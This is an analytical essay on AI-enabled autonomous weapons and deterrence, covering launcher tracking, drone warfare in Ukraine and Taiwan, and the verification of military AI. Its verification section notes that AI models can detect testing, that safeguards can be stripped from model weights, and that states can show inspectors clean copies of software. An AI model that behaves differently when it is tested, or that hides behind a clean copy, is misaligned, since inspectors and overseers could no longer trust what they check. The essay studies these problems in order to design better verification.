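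A state can test how well such a system tracks launchers by following them during a rival's peacetime exercises and checking the results afterwards, much as American submarines practised trailing Soviet ones. Loss argues that nobody can validate such a system in the real world without risking nuclear escalation, but that is true only of the strike itself. The main remaining uncertainty would be how the rival would behave in a war, which would almost certainly differ from its behaviour in peacetime.

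### What a partial success is worth

Five surviving launchers could destroy five cities, and few political aims would be worth that. NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes an optimistic school which holds that, for this reason, even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. This view has some historical support. Ludvik observes that great powers have considered disarming strikes against small nuclear arsenals in past crises but have never carried one out. He attributes this restraint above all to conventional deterrence, and also to alliances, norms and geography.

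A leader who already expects a nuclear attack, however, is choosing between facing 100 launchers and facing five, so a strike that misses a few may look much better than waiting. Loss calls the ability to carry out such a strike a "good enough" counterforce capability. It might never tempt a government to start a war in calm times, but it would make that government readier to strike first in a crisis. Missile defence would add to the temptation, a point made in the fuller version of the Foundation's essay on AI Frontiers. If each remaining launcher fired one missile and defences stopped 80 per cent of them, on average only one of the five would get through.

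### Fear before the capability exists

The owner of the launchers cannot see how good the attacker's software is. Suppose the software finds each of 100 launchers with a probability of 0.8. About 20 would survive, and the chance of losing them all is practically zero. But if the owner thinks there is a one in four chance that the true figure is 0.999, it sees about a 23 per cent chance of losing everything (0.25 × 0.905). The owner may act on that fear even though the attacker could not come close to disarming it.

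Some responses would be harmless, such as building decoys or sending more submarines to sea, but others would not. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) suggests that if a military showed in an exercise or a regional war that its drone swarms could find and destroy missile launchers, a nuclear power that relied on such launchers might put more warheads on missiles that it could fire on warning of an attack. This would make a false warning more dangerous. According to the article, launchers are likely to become vulnerable sooner than submarines, because the technology for searching the oceans is less mature.

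Lieber and Press accept that better counterforce could lead to arms races and dangerous deployments, but they still want the United States to improve it. They argue that restraint would achieve little because modern conventional war already depends on the same sensors and precise weapons. Their recommendation is hard to reconcile with the fourth premise, but their point about sensors is important. A state that trained drones to find conventional missile trucks on a battlefield might gain much of what it needs to hunt nuclear ones, and its rival would have to judge whether that was the purpose.

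### The strike on Russia's bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with small drones it had smuggled close to them. The Security Service of Ukraine's *June 1, 2025* describes more than a year and a half of secret preparation for the operation, called Spiderweb. OSW, a Warsaw research centre, lists four bases the service said it had hit, including Belaya in Siberia and Olenya in the far north. The service claimed to have hit 41 aircraft and eliminated 34 per cent of Russia's strategic cruise missile carriers. The targets included Tu-95 bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons and which Russia had been using to launch conventional missiles at Ukraine.

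AI had a limited role. Firstpost's *Ukraine releases new footage of daring AI drone strikes* (2025) quotes the service as saying the drones combined autonomous algorithms with "manual operator intervention". Janes, a defence publisher, concludes that pilots probably steered the drones to their targets by remote control. Some drones lost their signal and continued on a planned route using what the service called artificial intelligence. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) attributes the navigation to ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot that can hold a course without a learned model. It also cites reports that Ukraine trained AI on old Russian aircraft in museums so that the drones could hit the bombers' weak spots. If so, the learning took place before launch and helped with the last of the five steps.

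The operation is weak evidence about whether hidden forces can be found, because the bombers were parked in the open at known bases and Ukraine did not need to track them. It does show that cheap conventional weapons can damage part of a nuclear force deep inside a large country. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but it still had its silos, mobile launchers and submarines, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up with. A state that feared losing its whole deterrent to a nuclear rival might react differently.

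### Shared command networks

A learning system could also threaten a rival's ability to launch a second strike without looking for its missiles. Nuclear forces need radars, communications links and command posts, and states use some of these for conventional forces too. The Arms Control Association notes that the American plan for linking all conventional command networks includes integration with nuclear command where "appropriate". Attacks on shared systems could cut a rival's leaders off from their nuclear weapons even if the attacker meant only to win a conventional battle.

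Suppose planning software ranks targets by how much their loss would disrupt the enemy's air defences. An ordinary relay station scores 10, and a shared station that also carries nuclear orders scores 15 because it is larger and busier. If the software ignores nuclear risk, it recommends the shared station first, even if every part of it works as tested. Officers could put shared stations on a list of forbidden targets, but they would have to know which stations are shared, and a rival has reason to keep that secret.

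Accidents could have the same effect. A reconnaissance drone deep inside a rival's territory might crash into a launcher, or the rival might mistake it for an attack drone. Kimball warns that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting plans could strike nuclear infrastructure and provoke retaliation. He writes that India launched such an attack in its 2025 war with Pakistan. He does not name the target or explain what AI contributed, so the case is weak evidence about learning systems.

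Horowitz is less worried about conventional war in general, because nuclear powers already plan for the possibility of losing one. He accepts that shared command networks complicate this reassurance. A government may have prepared to lose a battle but not to suddenly lose contact with its missiles during one.

### Nuclear weapons without crews

A state that fears for its launchers and submarines might turn to uncrewed nuclear weapons. In 2018 President Putin described an underwater drone, now called Poseidon, that would carry a large nuclear warhead. In theory Russia could leave it near an enemy's coast for years. Horowitz reports disagreement over how close it is to deployment. In August 2026 Schwartz and Horowitz still listed underwater drones among the weapons Russia was developing to get around missile defences.

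Such weapons could support stability. A drone that stays at sea for months is harder to catch in port than a submarine that has to bring its crew home, which could help a state with few nuclear weapons. Poseidon would also be poorly suited to a disarming strike, since a torpedo can reach ports and coastal cities but not silos far inland. That makes it mostly a "good" weapon by Schelling's standard.

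The main problem is control, because the sea that hides the drone also makes it hard to contact, and there is no captain aboard to question a strange order or notice that a war has not started. Its designers have to choose whether it waits for a signal it may never receive or can act without one. The United States has kept people aboard its new B-21 bomber. Robin Rand, the general then in charge of its bomber forces, said in 2016 that he liked "the man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions.

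### Whether secure states are more careful

There is some support for Horowitz's claim that states confident in their second strike take fewer dangerous risks with AI. He contrasts the caution of American officials with Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons.

The logic is sound, but Russia is an awkward example. It has silos, mobile launchers and submarines, so few states should find it easier to retaliate. Horowitz explains its behaviour by its perceived conventional weakness, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. Worry about future missile defences could also explain it. Both explanations are plausible, but if analysts infer a state's confidence from the risks it takes, no evidence could prove the claim wrong. Analysts could test the claim fairly by measuring confidence separately, for example from internal documents or from how many submarines a state keeps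 at sea, and then checking whether it predicts how the state uses AI. They would also have to separate the effects of insecurity from those of type of government, since North Korea is both insecure and autocratic, and Horowitz expects each to encourage automation.

Even if the claim is right, it concerns how a state manages its own nuclear forces. A state can be cautious with those and still work hard to find its rival's. The United States has kept people in charge of its nuclear weapons, but it has trailed Soviet submarines, hunted Iraqi launchers and trained software to track submarines. If this kind of searching undermines a weaker rival's confidence in its nuclear forces, Horowitz's own argument implies that the rival will be more tempted to automate them in dangerous ways.

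## Autonomous forces and conventional deterrence

Most autonomous weapons will defend or attack trenches, ports and airfields rather than hunt for nuclear missiles. The fifth premise is that if these weapons learn responsibly, they make conventional attack harder without reducing the attacker's losses. But the same drones could make an invasion less likely to succeed and also reduce the attacker's losses.

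### Why quick victories matter

Gerson (2009), in *Conventional Deterrence in the Second Nuclear Age*, draws three points from earlier research. States that consider starting a conventional war usually want it to be short, because long wars can ruin economies and bring down governments. A defender therefore deters them mainly by denial, which means convincing them that they cannot win quickly. The political scientist John Mearsheimer, whom Gerson quotes, called the threat of a war of attrition "the bedrock of conventional deterrence". Finally, the forces closest to the likely battlefield matter most, so a state can be stronger than its rival overall and still fail to deter it.

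An attacker who wants a quick victory may try a fait accompli, seizing a limited objective before the defender's allies can arrive and then daring them to take it back. Gerson reports that some analysts see China's plans for Taiwan this way. A nuclear arsenal may not deter such an attack. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 even though Britain had nuclear weapons.

Suppose an attacker values a quick victory at 100 and its losses in a short war at 20. If the attack stalls, it gains nothing and suffers losses of 150 in a long war. Attacking is then worthwhile if the chance of a quick victory is above about 65 per cent (150/230). If the defender's drones reduce that chance from 70 to 50 per cent, they deter the attack. But suppose the attacker also has drones, and loses machines where it would have lost soldiers. If this halves its losses, to 10 in a short war and 75 in a long one,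 attacking is worthwhile above about 45 per cent (75/165), and the attack goes ahead. Evidence that drones help defenders is therefore not enough to establish the premise.

### What drones have done in Ukraine

There is plenty of evidence that drones help defenders. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks*, neither the Russian nor the Ukrainian army has been able to manoeuvre on a large scale since late 2023. Drones watch and strike so much of the area within 15 to 25 kilometres of the front that both armies have to disperse, and an army that cannot gather its forces without being seen will struggle to break through. Estimates of this "kill zone" vary, and an analysis on the website Re: Russia puts it at 50 to 60 kilometres.

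Attacking now brings very heavy losses. Ukraine's defence minister, in a figure reported by Re: Russia, estimated that Russia loses about 200 personnel for each square kilometre it takes. At that rate, Russia would lose 300,000 people, as many as it called up in 2022, to take 1,500 square kilometres, roughly the area of Greater London. The minister has an obvious interest in a high figure, but other reports also suggest that Russia is struggling. In November 2026 the commander of Ukraine's air assault forces told journalists that heavy casualties were limiting the Russian offensive (Moroziuk, 2026, *Russia's advance in Ukraine has slowed significantly, Air Assault Forces commander says*). At the end of that month, *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026) counted a sixth consecutive week in which Russia lost more ground than it took, although Ukraine gained no ground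 that week either.

Attackers have adapted. *Russia steps up fixed-wing drone use near Lyman as ground freezes* (Vivdych, 2026) describes Russian soldiers trying to slip through in groups of two to four. CEPA, a Washington think tank, considers Ukraine's wall of drones effective but not decisive, because Russia has moved its artillery and command posts further back and accepted heavy infantry losses.

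This evidence shows that drones can prolong a war, but not that the prospect of such a war deters anyone. Russia invaded in 2022, before this kind of defence existed. Russia has kept fighting despite its losses, but that does not refute Mearsheimer, because a government may find it harder to abandon a war of attrition than to decide against starting one.

The other, more troubling limit is that drones help whichever side is holding ground, and in much of eastern Ukraine that is Russia. Drones make it harder to seize territory in a fait accompli, but an aggressor that manages it in a few days can then use them to defend what it took.

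### Defending Taiwan

An invasion force would have to cross at least 130 kilometres of sea to reach Taiwan, which should suit a defender with drones. Its soldiers could not spread out in groups of two to four or hide among trees, as they could on land. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded American forces in the region, said he wanted to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape" that would delay an invasion while other forces arrived. This plan is denial in Gerson's sense, because it aims to prevent a quick victory.

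Even after successful first landings, an amphibious force would need a constant flow of fuel, ammunition and reinforcements through vulnerable ports or temporary piers, according to The Strategist, an Australian policy site. The attack might therefore turn into a contest of endurance.

Ukraine's experience only partly applies to Taiwan. A small drone with a range of 25 kilometres could reach ships only in the last part of their crossing, so Taiwan would also need larger and more expensive drones. Ukraine receives supplies by land from its neighbours, whereas China could blockade Taiwan and wait for the island's stock of drones to run down. China could also attack Taiwan's launch sites with its own drones.

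### How drones can help an attacker

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) that autonomous weapons make wars easier to start because fewer of the attacker's own soldiers die. A strong state could invade a weak one with less opposition at home. They also expect equally matched states to fight more low-intensity conflicts, any of which might escalate. They assume for the sake of argument that the weapons kill no more civilians than human soldiers would, and still expect wars to become more frequent.

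This is a serious challenge to the premise because better learning does not solve the problem. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that the problem gets worse as the weapons improve. A drone that makes fewer mistakes is a better substitute for a soldier, which makes it politically easier to launch an attack.

How much saving soldiers matters depends on the government. Russia's losses in Ukraine suggest that some leaders will tolerate enormous casualties, so it would change their decisions less. The argument applies better to democracies, where voters can punish leaders for deaths. It also holds only if the war stays far away. A defender with long-range drones may damage the attacker's cities even if the attacker loses few soldiers.

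Attackers can also use autonomous weapons to surprise defenders. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) describes a Chinese idea called latent warfare, in which a military places such weapons near important targets in peacetime and activates them when a conflict begins. Ukraine's strike on Russian bombers with smuggled drones used a similar method. Such an attack doesn't need a visible troop build-up, which is often a defender's best warning.

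Low prices also help attackers. The Hoover Institution reports that a typical Ukrainian ground robot costs about $24,000, so a brigade can buy 77 for the price of one armoured infantry vehicle. Ukrainian units increasingly use these robots to take and hold ground. Hoover thinks armoured forces might eventually cross the kill zone again with better defences against drones. If so, the defender's present advantage may be temporary.

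### Advantages that last only months

The lead in drones has already shifted between Ukraine and Russia during the war. CEPA reports that Russia narrowed Ukraine's early advantage during 2025. Open Forum's *Ukraine's drones take the fight to Russia* says Russia seemed to be ahead at the start of 2026, when its satellite-connected drones were striking deeper behind the front. Later that year, the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* found that the balance had shifted significantly towards Ukraine. Re: Russia attributes the change partly to a new Ukrainian drone, the Hornet, and partly to Russia losing access to the Starlink satellite network, so learning software was at most one cause among several.

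Short-lived advantages make deterrence harder because the defender has to be ready at all times, while the attacker chooses when to start. If a rival has a one in ten chance each month, independent of other months, of a lead large enough for a quick victory, it has about a 92 per cent chance of at least one such month in two years (1 − 0.9²⁴).

To use a temporary technological lead, an attacker must recognise it, trust it and win before it disappears. An invasion across a strait takes months to prepare, so a six-week lead could be gone before the ships have loaded, whereas a raid may take only a night. Rapid changes in technology therefore favour small surprise attacks more than large invasions.

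A defender's temporary lead has a similar weakness. A jammer that works for six weeks can deter for at most six weeks, and only if the rival knows about it. A reputation for quickly finding the next solution could deter for much longer, because an attacker would expect any early gains not to last. But this works only if the defender expects to survive the opening attack, so it would not deter an attacker who needs just three days to win.

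Countries already at war probably learn fastest because they see each day what works, while militaries at peace rely on exercises and footage from other countries' wars. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that militaries absorb AI over years rather than months. If both sides are already fighting, the benefits of rapid learning may largely cancel out. The danger arises when a state comes out of one war with an experienced drone force and threatens a neighbour that has been at peace. Ukraine's decision to share its combat data with allies reduces this gap in experience, though data cannot replace trained crews and factories used to changing their designs.

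### Showing resolve without soldiers

During the Cold War, the United States kept troops in West Germany who could not have defeated a Soviet invasion alone. *Deterrence in the Drone Age* (Zegart, 2014) says "they were deployed to die", because their deaths would have drawn their country into the war. In the usual theory, such costly signals are the most convincing because a bluffing state would not risk its people. Drones on the same border would show much less commitment.

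Zegart disagrees with the theory that costly signals make threats more credible. She argues that sending soldiers shows a government is willing to start fighting, but not that it will continue once they begin to die. A threat to send drones every day for years is easier to believe because voters have little reason to stop the campaign. Her later article, *Cheap fights, credible threats*, adds that precise punishment may affect an enemy's psychology. It uses a survey of 259 foreign military officers, who judged costly signals less credible than theorists had assumed. According to Stanford, the officers were studying at two American military colleges between 2015 and 2017. Their answers are informed opinions about threats and do not show how governments respond to them.

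Zegart's argument is persuasive for the case it was designed to address, where a state with advanced armed drones threatens one that has none. Russia and China have drones, so a campaign against either would not stay cheap. Some evidence from counterterrorism also counts against the argument. The Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021) summarises research by Grieco and Hutto, who found that drones do serious harm to terrorists but make it harder to communicate clear threats and promises of restraint. People who live under constant surveillance and occasional strikes may not believe that good behaviour will protect them.

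Resolve matters less to a defender whose drones can sink an invasion fleet, since threats of denial are easier to believe anyway.

### What happens when a drone is lost

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) used this contrast to introduce an experiment on whether the presence of a crew explained the different responses.

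He randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan an American response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft flying over an American ally. He told four teams that the aircraft was a Predator drone and the other three that it was a crewed plane whose four occupants had all died. Everything else was the same.

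| | Drone lost | Crewed aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that recommended military strikes | 0 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| Typical response | Diplomatic protest, fighter escorts or a show of force | Strikes on air defences or other military targets |
| Typical mood | Jokes, such as sending Katunia a bill | "The gloves are off" |

Seven teams is a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be chance. If three of the teams would have recommended strikes whatever they had lost, chance would have put all three in the crewed group only once in 35 times. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers. They favoured stronger retaliation for the loss of a crewed aircraft than for the loss of a drone, even when the pilot had been rescued, so deaths do not explain the whole difference.

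The teams still saw some value in the drone. Several players worried that doing nothing would invite further attacks, and one team threatened force if there was another. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if losses mount. His players were American, faced no live opponent and were advising a commander, not answering to voters. The drone was an old model that some of them considered disposable. It was also remotely piloted, and the games did not test what happens when an autonomous weapon fires first.

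These results are good for crisis stability, but they create a problem for deterrence. A rival that expects no retaliation has less reason not to attack drones, and in another wargame Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot them down. If a state guards a disputed reef with 20 drones, its rival could destroy one every month without ever giving the state enough reason to fight. The same attacks on 20 crewed boats would probably cause a war in the first month. China's early attacks on unmanned targets in the RAND wargame followed this logic.

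A state could avoid this problem by keeping some people alongside its machines. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also recommend this, though their aim is to keep war politically difficult.

### Sacks's four situations

Sacks proposes another way to make a force without soldiers convincing. In his example, a defender blockades an area with autonomous weapons that attack any foreign vessel that comes too close. The attacker approaches with crewed ships. The outcome depends on whether the weapons reliably work as intended and whether the defender has communicated this.

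| | Attacker believes the weapons are reliable | Attacker is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons are reliable | Tripwire deterrence: both sides know what crossing the line will cause | Single-side uncertainty: the attacker may test a line that is real |
| Weapons are unreliable | Tripwire bluff: deterrence lasts until the attacker discovers the truth | Brinkmanship deterrence: neither side knows what will happen |

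Sacks considers the first situation the most stable. He therefore thinks states should test such weapons where rivals can watch, even though this reveals some secrets.

His framework is useful because it shows that reliability and reputation can differ. It also partly answers the problem with drones and resolve, because if the blockade will certainly fire, the attacker does not need to guess whether the defender cares enough. But the troops in West Germany deterred by threatening a larger war, whereas the blockade threatens only the ships that cross the line. An attacker willing to lose ten ships might cross anyway, and the framework does not cover what either government would do next.

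It also assumes the weapons are reliable, but if they learn, the defender's tripwire could become a bluff without the defender knowing it. Perfectly reliable weapons would also be dangerous, because they would attack anything that crossed the line, including a fishing boat or a warship that had lost its steering.

### The stability-instability paradox

When both sides have nuclear weapons, stability at the nuclear level can make smaller wars more likely, a problem known as the stability-instability paradox. If each side is confident that the other will not risk nuclear war, either may feel free to fight with conventional weapons. Gerson describes a version in which a nuclear-armed state seizes a neighbour's territory and then uses nuclear threats to keep the United States out.

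Suppose a state would gain 10 by taking a border district and lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. If a small war has a 2 per cent chance of turning nuclear, the expected loss is 20, so the state does not attack. If safer weapons and better warning reduce the chance to 0.5 per cent, the expected loss falls to 5 and the attack becomes worthwhile. Fighting one such war a year for ten years would carry about a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war (1 − 0.995¹⁰), compared with no risk from this source if the state never attacked. Careful learning could therefore increase the overall risk of nuclear war even if it made each conflict less likely to turn nuclear.

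States do not always give in to the temptation the paradox describes. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a nuclear power can coerce another with limited conventional force if it has both an effective limited option and a strong second-strike capability. But it has to win while staying below its rival's threshold for escalation, which is difficult. Drones could make limited options easier to find. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* finds that nuclear risk makes war more dangerous for the attacker but also makes the defender less willing to fight back, so the defender may need stronger conventional forces to remain credible. That is a reason to value drones that can stop an attack at the border, before the defender has to decide whether to escalate.

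The four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is a recent test of deterrence. Gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir that April, and India blamed Pakistan. Perry World House notes that the fighting quickly grew to include Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan, and calls it a rare conventional conflict between nuclear powers.

The conflict shows that nuclear weapons on both sides do not prevent conventional fighting, but it is weaker evidence that they encourage it. India and Pakistan had fought several wars before either had a nuclear arsenal, so the dispute over Kashmir could explain the conflict without the paradox. Fear of nuclear war may have ended the fighting quickly, or both governments may have decided they had done enough.

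The conflict also does not show how AI affects deterrence. Both sides used drones, but Perry World House does not attribute the outbreak or the escalation to them. Lin-Greenberg's results suggest that replacing pilots with drones would make losses in a future clash easier to ignore, while Simmons-Edler and colleagues would expect the clash to start more readily. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to measure both how often such rivals fight and how far each fight escalates.

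## Whether a rival can see that a system learns responsibly

The sixth premise is that rivals can see that the learning is responsible. India and Pakistan can count many of each other's drones from satellite pictures, but the pictures don't show how developers trained the software or who approved the last update. If rivals can't see this, they have to plan for the worst the weapons might do, and a state's care in training them does little to reassure anyone.

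### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known account of this problem in a 1978 article, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. A state that arms only to protect itself can still make its neighbours less secure, because they can't be sure what the weapons are for. If they arm in response, the first state may end up no safer than before, even though nobody wanted a war.

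Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when weapons for attack look the same as weapons for defence. It eases when the weapons look different. A state that builds fortifications along its border can protect itself without alarming its neighbours, because fortifications can't be used to invade. A state that buys tanks and bridging equipment instead reveals that it may be planning to attack.

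It is hard to tell whether an autonomous weapon is meant for defence or attack, since a drone that can stop an assault on a trench can also support one. Learning makes this harder, because a weapon's purpose can change while its appearance stays the same. Suppose software keeps a crewless patrol boat within 20 kilometres of its own coast. An update that raises the limit to 200 kilometres could allow the boat to join an invasion, but it would look the same in satellite images.

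A state can show restraint through hardware. If an autonomous boat's fuel tank holds only enough for a 40-kilometre round trip, no software update can send it 200 kilometres out to sea, and a rival can estimate the tank's size from photographs. But the owner gives up some flexibility, and the rival learns only how far the boat can go, not what it will shoot at within that range.

### Why software is harder to inspect than a missile

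Inspectors have told similar-looking weapons apart before. A 1987 treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy its SS-20 missiles but let it keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors distinguished them by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Experts from either country could repeat the measurement, and a missile that passed the test would not normally change afterwards.

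Fujimoto and Benz find nothing comparable for AI. An inspector who obtained a copy of a weapon's software would have a very long list of numbers. Researchers are trying to work out what such numbers do, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept. The inspector could run the software on test images, but would learn only how it handles those images.

Even a rival that completely understood one version of the software could not tell from it whether the system learns responsibly. That depends on whether people in the organisation responsible for the system review each change, keep logs and are ready to reverse a bad update.

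Inspectors could more easily check that the software has not changed. A program called a hash function turns any file into a short code, and altering a single parameter produces a different code. A state could give its rival the code for an approved version without revealing the software, and inspectors could later compare it with the code for the version on a weapon. Inspectors would not learn from this how the software behaves, and they would also have to be sure that the weapon runs the file they checked.

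An inspection's findings apply only until the next update. Suppose inspectors need three weeks to examine a version, and the state releases a new one every 30 days. Even if they start on the day of release, their findings describe the software in service for only nine days of each cycle. If the state updates its weapons weekly, the findings are always out of date, and a weapon that learns in service could change before the inspectors leave.

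Large AI models have the same problem. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that anyone with access to a model's parameters can easily undo the training that makes the model refuse certain requests. A state would therefore have to prove both that the model was safe when inspectors saw it and that nobody had altered it since.

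### When openness is convincing

A rival that cannot judge the software directly may still learn something from a state's willingness to open its programme to inspection. This works only if a careless state would lose too much by doing the same.

Suppose a state gains 10 units if its rival believes that its weapons learn responsibly, because the rival then keeps its own forces calmer. A careful state loses 4 units by opening up, mainly through lost secrets. A state with drifting weapons loses 15, because it would first have to repeat neglected tests, reconstruct missing logs and withdraw its worst versions.

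| | Careful state | Drifting state | Drifting state with a clean copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of being believed | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of opening up | 4 | 15 | 6 |
| Net result | +6 | −5 | +4 |

In the first two cases, only the careful state opens up, so the rival can believe what it sees. The signal works when

cost to a careful state < value of being believed < cost to a drifting state.

Now suppose the drifting state can prepare a clean copy, a well-tested version to show inspectors while its weapons run something else. If preparing the copy lowers the state's payoff by 6, opening up to inspection still leaves it 4 better off. Both kinds of state then open up, and the rival can no longer tell them apart.

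Inspectors can prevent this without catching every clean copy. If they detect the deception with probability d, and a rival does not believe a state that is caught, the expected value of cheating is 10 × (1 − d) − 6, which is negative once d is above 40 per cent. If getting caught also brings a penalty of 10, such as new sanctions, the threshold falls to 20 per cent.

The signal also fails if the careful state loses too much by opening up. If it would lose 12, it stays closed as well, and the rival can't treat a refusal as evidence of drift. This may be the more realistic case for a weapon whose main advantage is its software.

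Patell and Guest identify another weakness. An aggressive state may gain more from being believed than a restrained one does, because it needs time to prepare. If the drifting state in the example gained 20 from being believed, it would open up even though it would lose 15 by doing so. That would be harmless if it kept up the improvements it had made, but it might abandon them once its rival relaxed.

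The calculation also assumes that each state knows which kind it is. A government may believe its weapons are still within their limits when they have drifted outside them. It would then accept inspection as readily as a careful state, and the inspectors might find a fault that its own testers had missed. Its openness would have been a misleading signal, but the inspection would still have made both sides safer.

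### Proposals for showing what cannot be seen

Several proposals could give a rival some of the missing information. They differ in how much they would reveal and how close they are to being implemented.

| Proposal | What a rival would learn | Secrets at risk | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware guarantees | Whether a chip has followed agreed rules | Few, if the design is sound | No, and it may take several years to develop |
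| Shared test results | How often the software fails in stated conditions | Weaknesses that a rival could exploit | Civilian testing standards are partly public, but militaries usually keep their results secret |
| Observed exercises | How some weapons behaved on one day | Range, sensors and tactics | Foreign observers have long attended some troop exercises, but these do not test updates |
| Published rules for changing software | What officials are supposed to do | Very few | Partly, in the American directive on autonomous weapons |
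| Weapons that can fire only after an attack | That the owner can't use them to strike first | How the weapon recognises an attack | No |
| Valuable assets held by a third party | What a state would lose by breaking its promise | Few | No |

The most ambitious technical proposal is to build guarantees into hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips with an added security processor that could let others verify what the chip has done and will do. In principle, it could confirm that a weapon was running an approved version of its software without revealing the software. This would make it much harder to mislead a rival by presenting a clean copy.

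Rivals would first have to trust the processor. They could design it together and justify every choice to each other, which would make it difficult for either side to hide a flaw. Hidden flaws are a realistic concern, since people have suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two encryption standards. Alternatively, each side could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. In a data centre, a lock would interrupt some work, but few militaries would accept this design in a weapon, because a rival might disable their forces by changing its own processor's output.

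International staff would also have to oversee the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of perhaps one finished device in 1,000. If a manufacturer had tampered with 1,000 devices, this would have about a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.999^1,000), but only about a 1 per cent chance if it had tampered with ten.

The larger problem is that the scheme targets the most powerful AI chips. Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of unregistered computing power would escape it, which may be tolerable if the aim is to control the largest models. But the small models on Ukrainian drones run on cheap chips, so the scheme would miss much of what a rival would want to check. The use of small models on cheap chips also weakens a proposal by Fujimoto and Benz to monitor the computing power that states use for military AI. They think computing power may track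 danger more closely in military systems than in AI generally, but present this as a hypothesis that needs research.

Sharing test results requires no new technology. Perry World House argues that because AI comes largely from private companies, the standards and methods for testing it are already partly public. Governments could therefore refer to them in an agreement more easily than to a classified programme. Two militaries could each promise to apply the same public standard before every release.

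Test results are more sensitive than test methods. If a state revealed that its software missed 30 per cent of vehicles in fog, its rival would know when to attack. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge the common criticism that arms control can cause instability by exposing such weaknesses. A state could report only whether each version had passed, but then its rival would have to trust the tester. The UK AI Security Institute has reported that some AI models can detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use.

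Rivals can judge a system directly by watching exercises, which is why Sacks wants states to test autonomous blockades in public. But a host can load clean copies of the software onto the weapons it displays. Observers would learn more if they could pick weapons at random from a depot and compare their software codes with the approved one. If 100 of 1,000 weapons ran a different version, a sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). If only ten did, the chance would be about 18 per cent.

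Observers of an exercise would get only limited evidence. If they saw fifty engagements without an error, they could be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below about 6 per cent under the conditions of that exercise. The state holding the exercise could also reveal the range and tactics of its weapons to the military most likely to fight them.

The remaining proposals come from Patell and Guest. Some of the measures in their study are close to responsible learning, although the study is not about learning weapons. They suggest that the US government should write down how it changes AI models, audit any removal of safeguards, restrict access to models that lack safeguards and make the process for changing a model's rules public. A rival could read these rules with almost no loss of American secrecy.

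The U.S. Department of Defense directive already provides something similar for autonomous weapons, because anyone can read its requirement to retest a changed system. But a rival can't see whether officials comply, and the president's order to revise the directive shows that the rules can change. Patell and Guest describe a related difficulty, the type-shift problem, in which new leaders or new aims can change a state's intentions after it has made a convincing promise. They also warn that revising the directive could alarm rivals, who might take it as a sign that the United States had developed new AI capabilities.

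Their more speculative measures are meant to make a promise hard to break. One, which they call an active shield, is a weapon that can fire only after its owner has been attacked. Its software would have to recognise an attack reliably, even though the owner might fake one to unlock the weapon and the enemy might hide one to keep it locked. Such weapons would also have to make up a large part of the arsenal, since the owner could otherwise attack with something else.

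Patell and Guest consider geographical limits more practical because the weapon only has to determine its own location. This is much easier than determining who started a war, although jamming and false navigation signals can still make it hard. A rival would still need to confirm that the owner could not remove the limit.

A state could also leave valuable assets with a third party, who would seize or destroy them if the state broke its promise. The assets might be AI chips in a foreign country that the state could use remotely. In a formal model of this arrangement, a large enough penalty can restrain a state even if its rival never learns whether its intentions are good. A state that would gain 8 by removing its weapons' limits during a war but lose assets worth 12 would keep the limits whatever its intentions. For learning weapons, though, someone would have to detect that the limits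 had gone, and a penalty cannot deter drift that the owner has not noticed.

Their last measure would automatically lock or destroy some of a state's key assets if credible evidence showed that it had struck first. They compare this with the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. A false report of a drone attack could be far more damaging than mistaken sanctions if it shut down a state's defences during a crisis.

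Any one of these measures would probably be too weak to reassure a rival, but Patell and Guest make a good case for combining them. A rival rarely needs to be certain. If its threshold for pre-emption is a 30 per cent chance of attack and it estimates the chance at 35 per cent, evidence that lowers the estimate to 25 per cent is enough to make it wait. The sixth premise is therefore easier to satisfy when both sides have high thresholds.

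### What governments have promised

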